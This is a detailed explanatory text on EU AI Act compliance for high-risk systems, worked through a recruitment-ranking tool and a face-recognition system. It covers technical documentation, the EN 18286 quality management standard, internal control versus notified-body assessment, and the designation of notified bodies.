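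For the ranking tool, a useful log entry would contain the time, the versions of the tool and the language model, the job description, the applicant's score and rank, and whether a recruiter opened the application. Without the language model's version, nobody could later tell whether a change in the rankings came from the applicants or from a supplier update.

Under Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the tool runs on the employer's servers, the employer keeps them instead. Six months is short for a recruitment dispute. If an applicant learns a year later that the tool ranked them last, the record of their application may be gone, even though the technical file still exists. Keeping logs longer would help, but they contain personal data, and data protection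 law limits how long a company can store it.

The instructions for use are the main source of information for employers. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must contain, including:

- the intended purpose, and foreseeable circumstances that may create risks;
- the accuracy that the employer can expect and the metrics behind it;
- information for interpreting the scores, and the measures for human oversight;
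- the changes that the provider has planned in advance;
- the maintenance that the tool needs, and how to collect and read the logs.

The instructions must give performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". This seems clearly appropriate for a tool that ranks people for jobs, because an employer that knows the tool shortlists 28% of women and 36% of men can watch for the same gap in its own vacancies. Article 13 covers only deployers, so it gives applicants no right to the instructions.

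### The technical file

The company must compile the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine points for it to cover. The annex, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* page, requires each item only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so the company can leave out photographs of a physical product, for example. Its own staff will assess the file first, since recruitment tools go through internal control. A market surveillance authority may read it years later.

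| Point of Annex IV | Contents for the ranking tool | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, connected software, user interface, instructions | Whether the brochure promises uses that the file leaves out, and whether the version on sale is the one in the file |
| 2. Elements and development | The bought-in model and how the company uses it, design choices, test data, planned changes, test logs and signed reports, security measures | Whether the company set its limits before the tests, and what it changed after a failure |
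| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures | Whether the figures match those in the test reports and the instructions |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the metrics suit the tool | Whether the company explains its choice between shortlisting rates and error rates |
| 5. Risk management | The risks, measures and judgements under Article 9 | Whether one risk, such as career breaks, has a complete trail from discovery to final judgement |
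| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the tool's life | Whether the list agrees with the software's release history and the supplier's model updates |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the company's other solutions | Whether the Official Journal has cited the standards, and which requirements they leave uncovered |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Whether it refers to this tool |
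| 9. Performance after release | The monitoring system and plan | Whether the plan would detect a fall in the share of women shortlisted |

Much of this involves checking one document against another, which can expose carelessness and some dishonesty. Repeating the worked test would provide much stronger evidence, but it requires the applications, the tool and the same version of the language model. Suppliers withdraw old models, and if the test used special categories of data, Article 4a will have required the company to delete that data. The file can preserve the counts and the method, but an authority may have to accept the counts without verifying them or run a new test on whatever version is then in use.

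The company must keep the file for ten years after it places the tool on the market or puts it into service, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* page. The same period applies to the declaration of conformity, the quality management system documentation and any decisions by a notified body. Each member state decides how the documents remain available if the provider goes bankrupt.

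With 60 employees, the company can probably use a simplified form for its technical file. The form is open to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees, and the Omnibus extended it to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Limits on turnover or assets also apply. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the Commission must create the form and notified bodies must accept it. A firm that wants to simplify its file must use this form.

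The form makes Annex IV easier to complete but does not reduce the testing required under Articles 9, 10 and 15. Keeping that testing in full seems right, because the risk to applicants depends on how many people the tool ranks, and a firm with ten employees can sell to employers all over Europe. The questions in the form will matter a great deal, because if it has only a small box for point 4, few companies will explain their metrics as fully as the worked test requires.

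### The model supplier and Article 25

The company is the ranking tool's provider, and the language model's developer is the company's supplier. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes developers of general-purpose models from firms that adapt them, firms that build them into products, and deployers. The company builds a model into a product, and it must answer for the whole tool although it understands only part of it.

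Article 25(4) requires the company and the supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply fully with the Act (European Commission, *Article 25*). For the ranking tool, this could include the model's known weaknesses in each language, bias test results, access for the company's own tests, and notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a version. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

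The article does not cover what happens if the supplier refuses. A firm with 60 employees has little bargaining power with a large AI developer, and it remains responsible for conformity whatever the contract contains. Punzi and colleagues point out that a model's developer owes its customers only high-level documentation, while the more detailed file goes to the authorities. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, but it had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote.

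Three changes could alter who is responsible, or start the assessment again:

- **An employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants.** The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the chatbot's original provider has clearly ruled out such a change, the employer owes all nine points of Annex IV and has no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to write them.
- **An employer replaces the ranking tool's language model.** This may be a substantial modification. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page explains, that means a change after release that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If so, the employer becomes the provider.
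- **The supplier updates the model.** The company remains the provider, but its tool may now behave differently. If the company described such updates in its first assessment, along with the tests it would run after each one, it can continue. If it did not, and the update affects compliance, it needs a new assessment.

The last case will probably be the most common. It gives the company a strong reason to insist on a fixed version of the model, or at least on enough notice to repeat its tests.

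### Turning the articles into checks

Researchers have tried to turn these broad requirements into checklists for companies. Punzi and colleagues developed theirs with the software and compliance teams of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for a recruitment tool built on someone else's model. They split Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions about them. For some of the questions, they also list suitable evidence.

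One question is which features of an applicant the provider assumes will predict performance at work. The company could answer with its instructions to the model, expert opinions and the ablation test on employment dates. With an open model, it could also directly analyse how much weight each feature carries, but with a closed model it can mostly only vary the input and observe the output. The choice of supplier therefore affects how much the company can prove, as well as how well the tool works. At least one item on the list predates the Omnibus, since it refers providers to Article 10(5) and not to Article 4a.

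*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) covers high-risk systems in general. It sorts the Act's requirements into eleven groups, breaks each into smaller parts, and attaches methods from standards, audit manuals and research. It labels each method as either a control, such as a documented procedure, or a test of how the system behaves, and notes whether it applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. The paper's example is a system from the car industry.

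The balance between controls and tests varies a lot between groups. Five of the seven methods for robustness and safety are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, so an assessor would confirm that a recruiter can override the ranking tool, but would not measure whether recruiters do so when the ranking is wrong. The only method for accuracy and uncertainty checks whether the model's stated confidence matches its performance. The ranking tool could pass that check and still shortlist too few women, so an assessor would also need the fairness methods, which are in another group.

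Simpler lists are quicker to use but easier to satisfy. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a page by a German research institute, turns the article into yes-or-no statements, one of which is that the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. The company in the worked test could answer yes before doing anything about the failed result. Punzi and colleagues ask why the provider chose its metrics, and a bad answer to that question is much more likely to be noticed.

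Software can collect some of the evidence. Punzi and colleagues suggest logging inputs and outputs and sending automatic alerts when a measure, such as the gap in shortlisting rates, crosses a limit. Someone still has to choose the measure and the limit. The researchers have not yet studied how companies use their list of 488 questions, so it is unclear whether two teams that worked through all of them would reach the same conclusion about the same tool.

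## EN 18286 and the provider's own conformity assessment

The ranking tool's provider has finished its tests and technical file, but it cannot sell the tool until it completes a conformity assessment. It does this through internal control, without an outside assessor.

Providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III must carry out their own conformity assessment. Only systems in the remaining area, biometrics, can require a notified body, as a recital to the Omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union confirms. The one exception is that if a product-safety law in Section A of Annex I also covers the system, the provider follows the procedure in that law.

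### The three checks

The procedure is very short. According to *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, which reproduces the legal text, the company must:

1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. examine the information in the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems;
3. verify that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

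For the second check, someone at the company reads the file to see, for example, whether the tool passed a new test after failing one on shortlisting women. Annex VI does not require the company to repeat any test. For the third check, that person compares the file with what the engineers do. If the monitoring plan includes a monthly comparison of shortlisting rates, someone must be assigned to make it and have the data to do so.

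Annex VI does not specify who carries out the checks, so the engineer who chose the fairness metrics may also decide whether they were appropriate. A careful company would instead give that task to a colleague who did not build the tool. The annex also does not require a separate assessment report.

### Declaration, CE marking and registration

If the company is satisfied, a named person signs the EU declaration of conformity on its behalf under Article 47. The declaration identifies the tool and its provider, lists the standards applied, and includes a statement that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. If other EU laws also require a declaration for the tool, one document covers them all.

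The company then affixes the CE marking. Because software has no casing to print it on, Article 48 allows a digital marking that users can easily reach through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The ranking tool's marking has no number, so an employer can see that the provider assessed the tool without a notified body.

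Finally, the company registers itself and the tool in the EU database under Article 49. The entry for a high-risk system is much fuller than the one for an exempt tool. It includes a short description of the data the system uses and how it works, a copy of the declaration, and the instructions for use. Job applicants, who have no right to the instructions under Article 13, should therefore be able to read them there. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

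No authority has to approve any of this before the first sale.

### What Article 17 requires

The first check concerns the company more than the tool. Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen subjects. The first is a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the company will handle modifications. The engineering subjects are design, development, testing, technical specifications and data management. Others cover risk management, monitoring after release, reports of serious incidents, communication with authorities and customers, record-keeping and resources. The last is an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

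The quality management system is meant to ensure that a company tests the next version of a tool as thoroughly as the first, even if the engineer who ran the first test has left. Its extent must be proportionate to the size of the organisation. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in financial law, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring and incidents.

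### From the article to a standard

EN 18286:2026 sets out how to build a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, publish it, and their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard contains both requirements and guidance, applies to any sector, and belongs to a wider set of standards still in preparation.

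The law firm CMS describes in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* how the October 2025 draft turns Article 17 into controls that a company can put in place and audit. These cover governance, documentation, evidence and the stages of a system's life. Only clauses with the word "shall" are mandatory for a company that wants to rely on the standard.

Article 17 requires "procedures" for managing modifications to an AI system. An auditable procedure needs more detail than a promise to review all changes carefully. For the ranking tool, it would name the engineer who repeats the fairness tests when the supplier announces a new language model, the manager who decides whether the change is substantial, and the place where they record the decision. An auditor can then pick one update from the past year and ask for the record.

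### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies already follow international management standards. ISO 9001 covers quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI management. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares both with Article 17. BSI, the British standards body, sells standards and audits, so it stands to benefit if companies need a new standard. The table below gives BSI's comparison and adds an invented procedure for the ranking tool to each row.

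| Subject in Article 17 | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Example for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Nothing | Nothing | A list of the changes that trigger a new assessment |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | General rules for making products | Requirements for processes; the company selects the controls | Limits for each fairness metric, signed before the test |
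| Data management | Nothing | Controls that the company may select | Rules for obtaining and labelling past applications |
| Post-market monitoring | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | A monthly comparison of shortlisting rates |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing | The name of the person who decides whether to report |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing | Nothing | A contact who can produce the technical file on request |

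The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said it had ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because it had found basic differences in overall objective and concept of risk.

ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company includes losing a customer or missing a deadline. The AI Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A ranking tool that marks down job applicants with career breaks may pose little commercial risk to its maker if no employer notices, but it still harms the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does include an assessment of effects on individuals and society, so a certified company has already done some of the work, but it still has to fill the gaps in the table.

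### How EN 18286 gained legal effect

Following a European standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only after the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Before that, the Commission must have requested the standard and assessed the finished text against the request and the law. Publication by CEN and CENELEC alone gives a standard no special status under the Act.

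EN 18286 took almost three and a half years to go from request to published reference. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the original request to May 2023 and notes that 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could comment on the draft. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission published the reference on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Providers of Annex III systems therefore have more than 13 months to introduce the standard before Article 17 applies to them.

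The presumption of conformity covers only the parts of Article 17 that Annex ZA of the standard maps to its clauses. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC points out that EN 18286 also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The standard treats these as part of the company's procedures. Following it perfectly therefore covers most of the first check in Annex VI but very little of the second, because the company still has to show by other means that its tool meets Articles 9 to 15.

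The legal basis for extending the Article 40 presumption to Article 17 is somewhat unclear. A recital in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* links the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for systems, whereas Article 17 places an obligation on providers. The Commission nevertheless requested a standard for Article 17 and published the standard's reference, and a recital to the Omnibus refers to standards that give a presumption for "requirements or obligations". The Commission evidently thinks the presumption can extend to Article 17, but only a court could settle the question.

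EN 18286 is voluntary. A company may design its own quality management system and explain why it satisfies Article 17. If the company follows the standard instead, an authority assumes that it complies unless the authority finds a reason to think otherwise.

### The missing standards and common specifications

EN 18286 was the first standard to reach the Official Journal for the AI Act. At that point, providers were still waiting for standards on risk management, data and bias, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment itself. Some exist as drafts, such as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers logging and is dated July 2026. The missing standards on bias and accuracy matter most for the ranking tool, because the company had to choose its own metrics and limits.

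The delay has several causes. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. In CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, trade union representatives who attended a JTC 21 meeting that November reported that the Commission had stressed how urgently it needed the "long-overdue" texts.

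Under Article 41, the Commission may write common specifications as a substitute for harmonised standards if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline, fail to follow the request, or deliver standards that do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the requirements concerned and none expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they put more pressure on providers, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

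In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use its power to adopt common specifications. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct, but it creates no presumption of conformity. If the bias standard is still missing in late 2027, guidance would help the ranking company choose a metric but would not protect it if an authority preferred another. A short common specification on a few metrics would help the company more, and probably applicants too.

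### Private bodies and public rights

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objects to leaving such choices to CEN and CENELEC at all. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's role. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group complained that the Commission had not required the standards bodies to disclose who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests those members represent, that the minutes were not public, and that big technology companies prevailed.

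The Commission has shifted its position on its role in standard-setting somewhat. In January, the European Commission (2025) told the group in answer to its questions that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce or for their process. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it acknowledged having a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. It cited a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor them. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, the European Parliament and member states can formally object to the standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

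The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against industry dominance, because the Commission does not hold the experts' affiliations and an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients. Civil society groups also have trouble affording years of meetings. The European Trade Union Confederation receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on all standards, not only those on AI. However, the working group responsible for EN 18286 has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms.

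*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and concluded that standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. An ombudsman cannot settle the political question of whether private bodies should make such choices.

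The objection has little force against EN 18286 itself, which mostly concerns procedures that have little effect on anyone's rights, such as which manager signs a test report. It has far more force against the standards on bias and accuracy, because setting them can involve choices about equality. Requiring companies to compare only error rates might be the right choice, but it would give the ranking tool a presumption of conformity despite its failure on shortlisting women.

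Legislators could hardly set metrics for every use of AI, and the Commission reasonably argues that drafting needs engineers from industry, but neither point is a reason to keep those engineers' employers secret. The Commission defends secrecy on the grounds that drafts and minutes are not yet law and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. A trade union should therefore be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission on request once the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, though by then it is too late to influence the text.

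### Smaller firms and the cost

Article 63 lets some providers meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way. It originally covered only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. The Omnibus extended it to all small and medium-sized enterprises, so the ranking company, with its staff of 60, qualifies. The Commission has to specify in guidelines which parts these providers may simplify. The requirements for the tool stay the same, as do the duties to monitor it and report serious incidents.

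Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- The Commission's explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500.
- A study that the think tank CEPS and its partners prepared for the Commission in the same year estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and €71,400 a year to maintain it.
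- Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This news article is a weaker source than the Commission's own documents.

The 2021 figures are based on a draft that the legislators later changed considerably, and they predate EN 18286. They do show why an average cost per system can mislead, since a large software company can spread the cost of one quality management system over fifty products, while the ranking company has only one product. For small firms, the Commission's guidelines on Article 63 may matter more than anything else it does about costs.

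### Providers as their own assessors

Critics of internal control object that providers assess their own work. The ranking company chose the metrics, set the limits and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Under Annex VI, the same company then checks whether it did all this properly. Besides the risk of dishonesty, a company that sincerely believes its recruiters' ratings were fair will probably overlook any weakness in them when it reviews its own file.

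Defenders reply that a company which signs a declaration is liable for it. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. If the ranking company had a turnover of €8 million, it would risk a fine of at most €240,000, less than the upper estimate for setting up a quality management system. An order to withdraw its only product would hurt it much more than the fine.

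Liability to the people affected is weaker still. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but it compensates for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, not for discrimination alone. A rejected applicant would usually have to sue the employer under equality law, and would first have to suspect that the tool was at fault. The comparison with ordinary product safety therefore makes internal control look stronger than it is, because the owner of a faulty appliance generally knows that it failed.

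Inspections could make up for this, because a market surveillance authority can demand the technical file without waiting for a victim to complain. Their effectiveness will depend on how many files the authorities examine.

The shortage of assessors is the best argument for internal control at the moment. The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* warns that notified bodies have limited capacity and that providers will all need them around the same date. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the Omnibus lets bodies notified under product-safety law assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, before they are designated under the Act. If every recruitment, education and credit-scoring system also needed an outside assessment, many providers would have to wait, including those with good products.

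The legislators recognised, however, that the shortage of assessors could end. A recital in the original Act describes the limited use of outside assessment as suitable "at least in an initial phase". Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough assessors are available.

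An outside assessor would also achieve less today than critics hope. The provider would pay for the assessment, and without standards on bias or accuracy the assessor would have no agreed limit to apply. It could find contradictions in the file and challenge a poor choice of metric, but the provider could answer that the Act permits the metric. Once those standards exist, the case for outside assessment of tools that decide who gets a job or a loan will be stronger. The Act takes the opposite approach for biometric systems, where a provider that applies harmonised standards in full may choose internal control instead of outside assessment.

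## A face-recognition system: assessment by an outside body

A company develops software that compares faces in camera footage with a watchlist of photographs. In 2028 it offers the software to a football stadium that wants to keep out banned people, and later to a police force that wants to search recorded footage for suspects. Under the Act, this is remote biometric identification, because the software recognises people at a distance without their active involvement. Point 1 of Annex III lists it as high-risk, along with emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes. Software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone, is not on the list.

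Software that passes the assessment can still be used unlawfully. Data protection law restricts what the stadium may do with visitors' faces. Article 5 prohibits most police use of live face recognition in public places, so the police force in this example searches recordings instead.

### When the company may assess itself

The text of Article 43(1) is on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page. If the company has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it may choose between internal control and the procedure in Annex VII, which involves a notified body. It must follow Annex VII if:

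- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- it has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but it has not applied them;
- the Official Journal has cited a standard with a restriction, in which case Annex VII applies only to the restricted part.

EN 18286 covers the quality management system, whereas Article 43(1) concerns the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 8 to 15, so following the standard does not let the company use internal control. Until standards or common specifications for the requirements in those articles appear, the company needs a notified body, however good its own evidence is.

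The rule is harder to apply if only some of the standards are ready. Suppose the Official Journal lists standards on logging and cybersecurity but none on accuracy or bias, and the company has applied both listed standards in full. Read literally, Article 43(1) might let the company assess itself, because it has applied every listed standard. Article 43(3) allows a similar choice for products under Annex I only if the standards cover "all requirements", and Article 43(1) lacks those words. But outside assessment is meant to make up for missing standards, and a standard on logging is a poor reason to skip the outside check on accuracy, so a cautious company would go to a notified body.

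Once the standards are complete, providers of face recognition can avoid outside assessment. The argument that a detailed standard leaves the provider less to decide, and therefore an assessor less to judge, seems weak here. I expect a standard to specify how to measure false matches, but someone still has to check that the company measured them properly, and a false match can get an innocent person arrested.

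### The applications and the audit

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure. The company makes two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the technical documentation of the face-recognition software. The first must include the technical documentation of every AI system that the quality management system covers.

The company may choose any notified body with the right designation. In each application, it must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body, which prevents it from applying to several and choosing the most favourable result. If a body refuses approval, the company can apply to another, but Article 45 requires the first body to tell the other notified bodies about the refusal.

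The notified body then audits the quality management system against Article 17 and gives the company a reasoned decision. EN 18286 helps at this stage because a quality management system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the Article 17 requirements that the standard covers.

### Examining the technical file

Under Annex VII, the notified body decides whether the results in the technical file are good enough, and it can ask for more.

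Suppose that, according to the file, the software wrongly matches one visitor in 1,000 and recognises 90% of the people on the watchlist. Suppose also that the stadium admits 30,000 people to a game, including 20 it has banned. The software would produce 18 correct alerts and about 30 false ones, so more than 60% of the alerts would concern people who are not banned. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the notified body still has to judge whether this accuracy is appropriate for a stadium.

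The body should also look at the size of the tests. Suppose the company tested the software on 400 Black women and found no false matches. When *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is 3/400, or 0.75%, more than seven times the rate for visitors overall. To show that the rate for Black women is at most 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a false match.

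The notified body can require the company to provide more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It also gets full access to the training, validation and test data as far as this is relevant and necessary for its work, including remote access if suitable.

The body can examine the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers set during training), only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and made a reasoned request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. For face recognition, the limits on access may matter less than they seem, because assessors can learn a lot by running the software on their own photographs.

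Access to the data may cause more trouble. If the company licensed its matching algorithm from a supplier, the training photographs are probably on the supplier's servers, so the company's written agreement with the supplier under Article 25(4) should give the notified body access to them.

Annex VII gives the notified body full access to test data where it needs them, which also conflicts with Article 4a. If the company uses data on ethnic origin to look for bias under that article, no other party may access the data, and the article contains no exception for notified bodies. One could argue that a body with a legal right of access is not an "other party", but the text does not settle this. The safest course may be for the body to collect its own test photographs, which would be expensive.

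### The certificate and later audits

If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" with its conclusions and any conditions. If not, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the notified body must explain what was wrong with it, and the company must retrain the model before applying again.

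A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, according to Article 44 in Osborne Clarke's merged text. The body can extend it by up to four years at a time, after a re-assessment. If the software stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the company corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The company can appeal.

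The company may release many versions of the software within four years, so the rules on changes probably matter more than the certificate's expiry date. The company must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, such as retraining the model on new photographs. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

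The notified body also periodically audits the quality management system. For these audits, the company must let the body into the premises where the company develops and tests the software, and the body may test the software again. Annex VII does not set an interval between audits, so one body could come every year and another much less often. A forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, is meant to make assessments more consistent. According to VDE, a German technical association, it will include checkpoints and the types of evidence required for each part of the Act.

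### Selling the software to the police

The company's certificate for the stadium does not cover sales to the police, because selling to the police changes the system's intended purpose. The company also cannot choose the notified body for the police version. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will put a system into service, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under Article 74(8), this is the data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. For systems intended for the EU's own institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

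A public authority does not depend on the company for future business, and it can handle sensitive police information. But if the software later proves faulty, the authority that approved it will also have to investigate it. The authority will also need staff who can test face-recognition software, and Article 43 does not specify whether it must meet the same standards of competence as other notified bodies.

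The authority has this role only in the Annex VII procedure. Once the company can apply a full set of standards, it may choose internal control for the police version too.

### Use before the assessment is complete

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may authorise the use of a specific system in its own country before the system's assessment is complete. The authority must have exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. A stadium that wants to enforce its bans would struggle to show such reasons.

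If a kidnapped child's life is in danger, the police may start using the software without authorisation, as long as they request it during the search or afterwards without undue delay. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and discard all results and outputs. The article does not cover what happens to evidence that officers found by following up a match.

The authority may grant an authorisation only if it concludes that the system complies with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The unfinished assessment is supposed to establish this compliance, so in practice the authority will have to rely on a quick look at the company's file. It must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. Article 46 exempts the police only from the conformity assessment, so the prohibitions in Article 5 still apply.

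### Who can become a notified body

Each member state has a notifying authority that designates notified bodies and monitors them. An applicant describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI it can handle. An applicant usually benefits from having an accreditation certificate, in which a national accreditation body confirms that the applicant meets the requirements. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

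Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help to design or market high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. A firm that helped the face-recognition company write its technical file therefore cannot assess that file. The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, which is the most obvious conflict of interest.

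A notified body must also have enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI. It may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for that work and needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate what the subcontractor does.

The European Union's amending law added Annex XIV, a list of codes that limit what each body may assess. AIB codes cover the three kinds of biometric system, AIP codes cover products under Annex I, and AIH codes cover the underlying technology. A body needs a combination of these codes, as these versions of the company's software show.

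| Version of the software | Codes that the notified body would probably need |
|---|---|
| Compares faces on video with a watchlist | AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and AIH 0204 (machine learning on images and video) |
| Also recognises voices | The same, plus AIH 0202 (signal and audio data) |
| Also estimates visitors' emotions | AIB 0201 and AIH 0204, plus AIB 0203 (emotion recognition) |
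| Searches footage with a general-purpose model | AIB 0201 and AIH 0301 (generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models) |
| Decides for itself which cameras to search, as an AI agent | AIB 0201 and AIH 0401 (emerging technologies, including agentic AI) |

A new feature can therefore force the company to look for another assessor. The codes do not cover the other seven areas of Annex III, such as recruitment. If the Commission ever requires outside assessment in those areas, it will have to add new codes, which it can do by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation.

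### How many bodies there are

There appears to be no reliable public count of the bodies designated so far. The European Commission must publish a list of them and keep it up to date, according to its *Article 35* page.

The clearest sign of progress for biometric systems came in March, when the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first body accredited for all three kinds of biometric system. Accreditation is only a step towards designation. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains on its *Notification* page that only bodies that a member state has notified to the Commission and the other member states may assess systems under the Act. *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, overstates this by reporting the accreditation as official authorisation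 to carry out assessments.

Member states were slow to set up the authorities that do this. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act. Team-NB later wrote that almost two years for setting up national designation procedures had passed "largely unused". Its members want to be designated, so they have an interest in saying this, but the study of member states also found delays.

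A single notified body could in theory serve the whole EU, since providers may use one in any member state, but it could charge what it liked and providers would have to queue. Relying on one body would also put existing certificates at risk. If a notified body closes down, its certificates can stay valid for nine months, but only if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems. If the only body closed, no other could do this, and the stadium's supplier would lose its certificate.

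### Systems that the AI Office supervises

The Omnibus created a separate arrangement for systems under the AI Office's supervision. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The stadium software is not among them, because it uses a model trained only to match faces. The arrangement would cover a tool for finding people in video if a large AI developer built it on its own general-purpose model and sold it.

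Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for assessing such a system before release if Article 43 requires an outside assessment. A recital names the Commission instead, but the difference is small because the AI Office is part of the Commission. The developer applies to the Commission, which must assign the assessment to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly.

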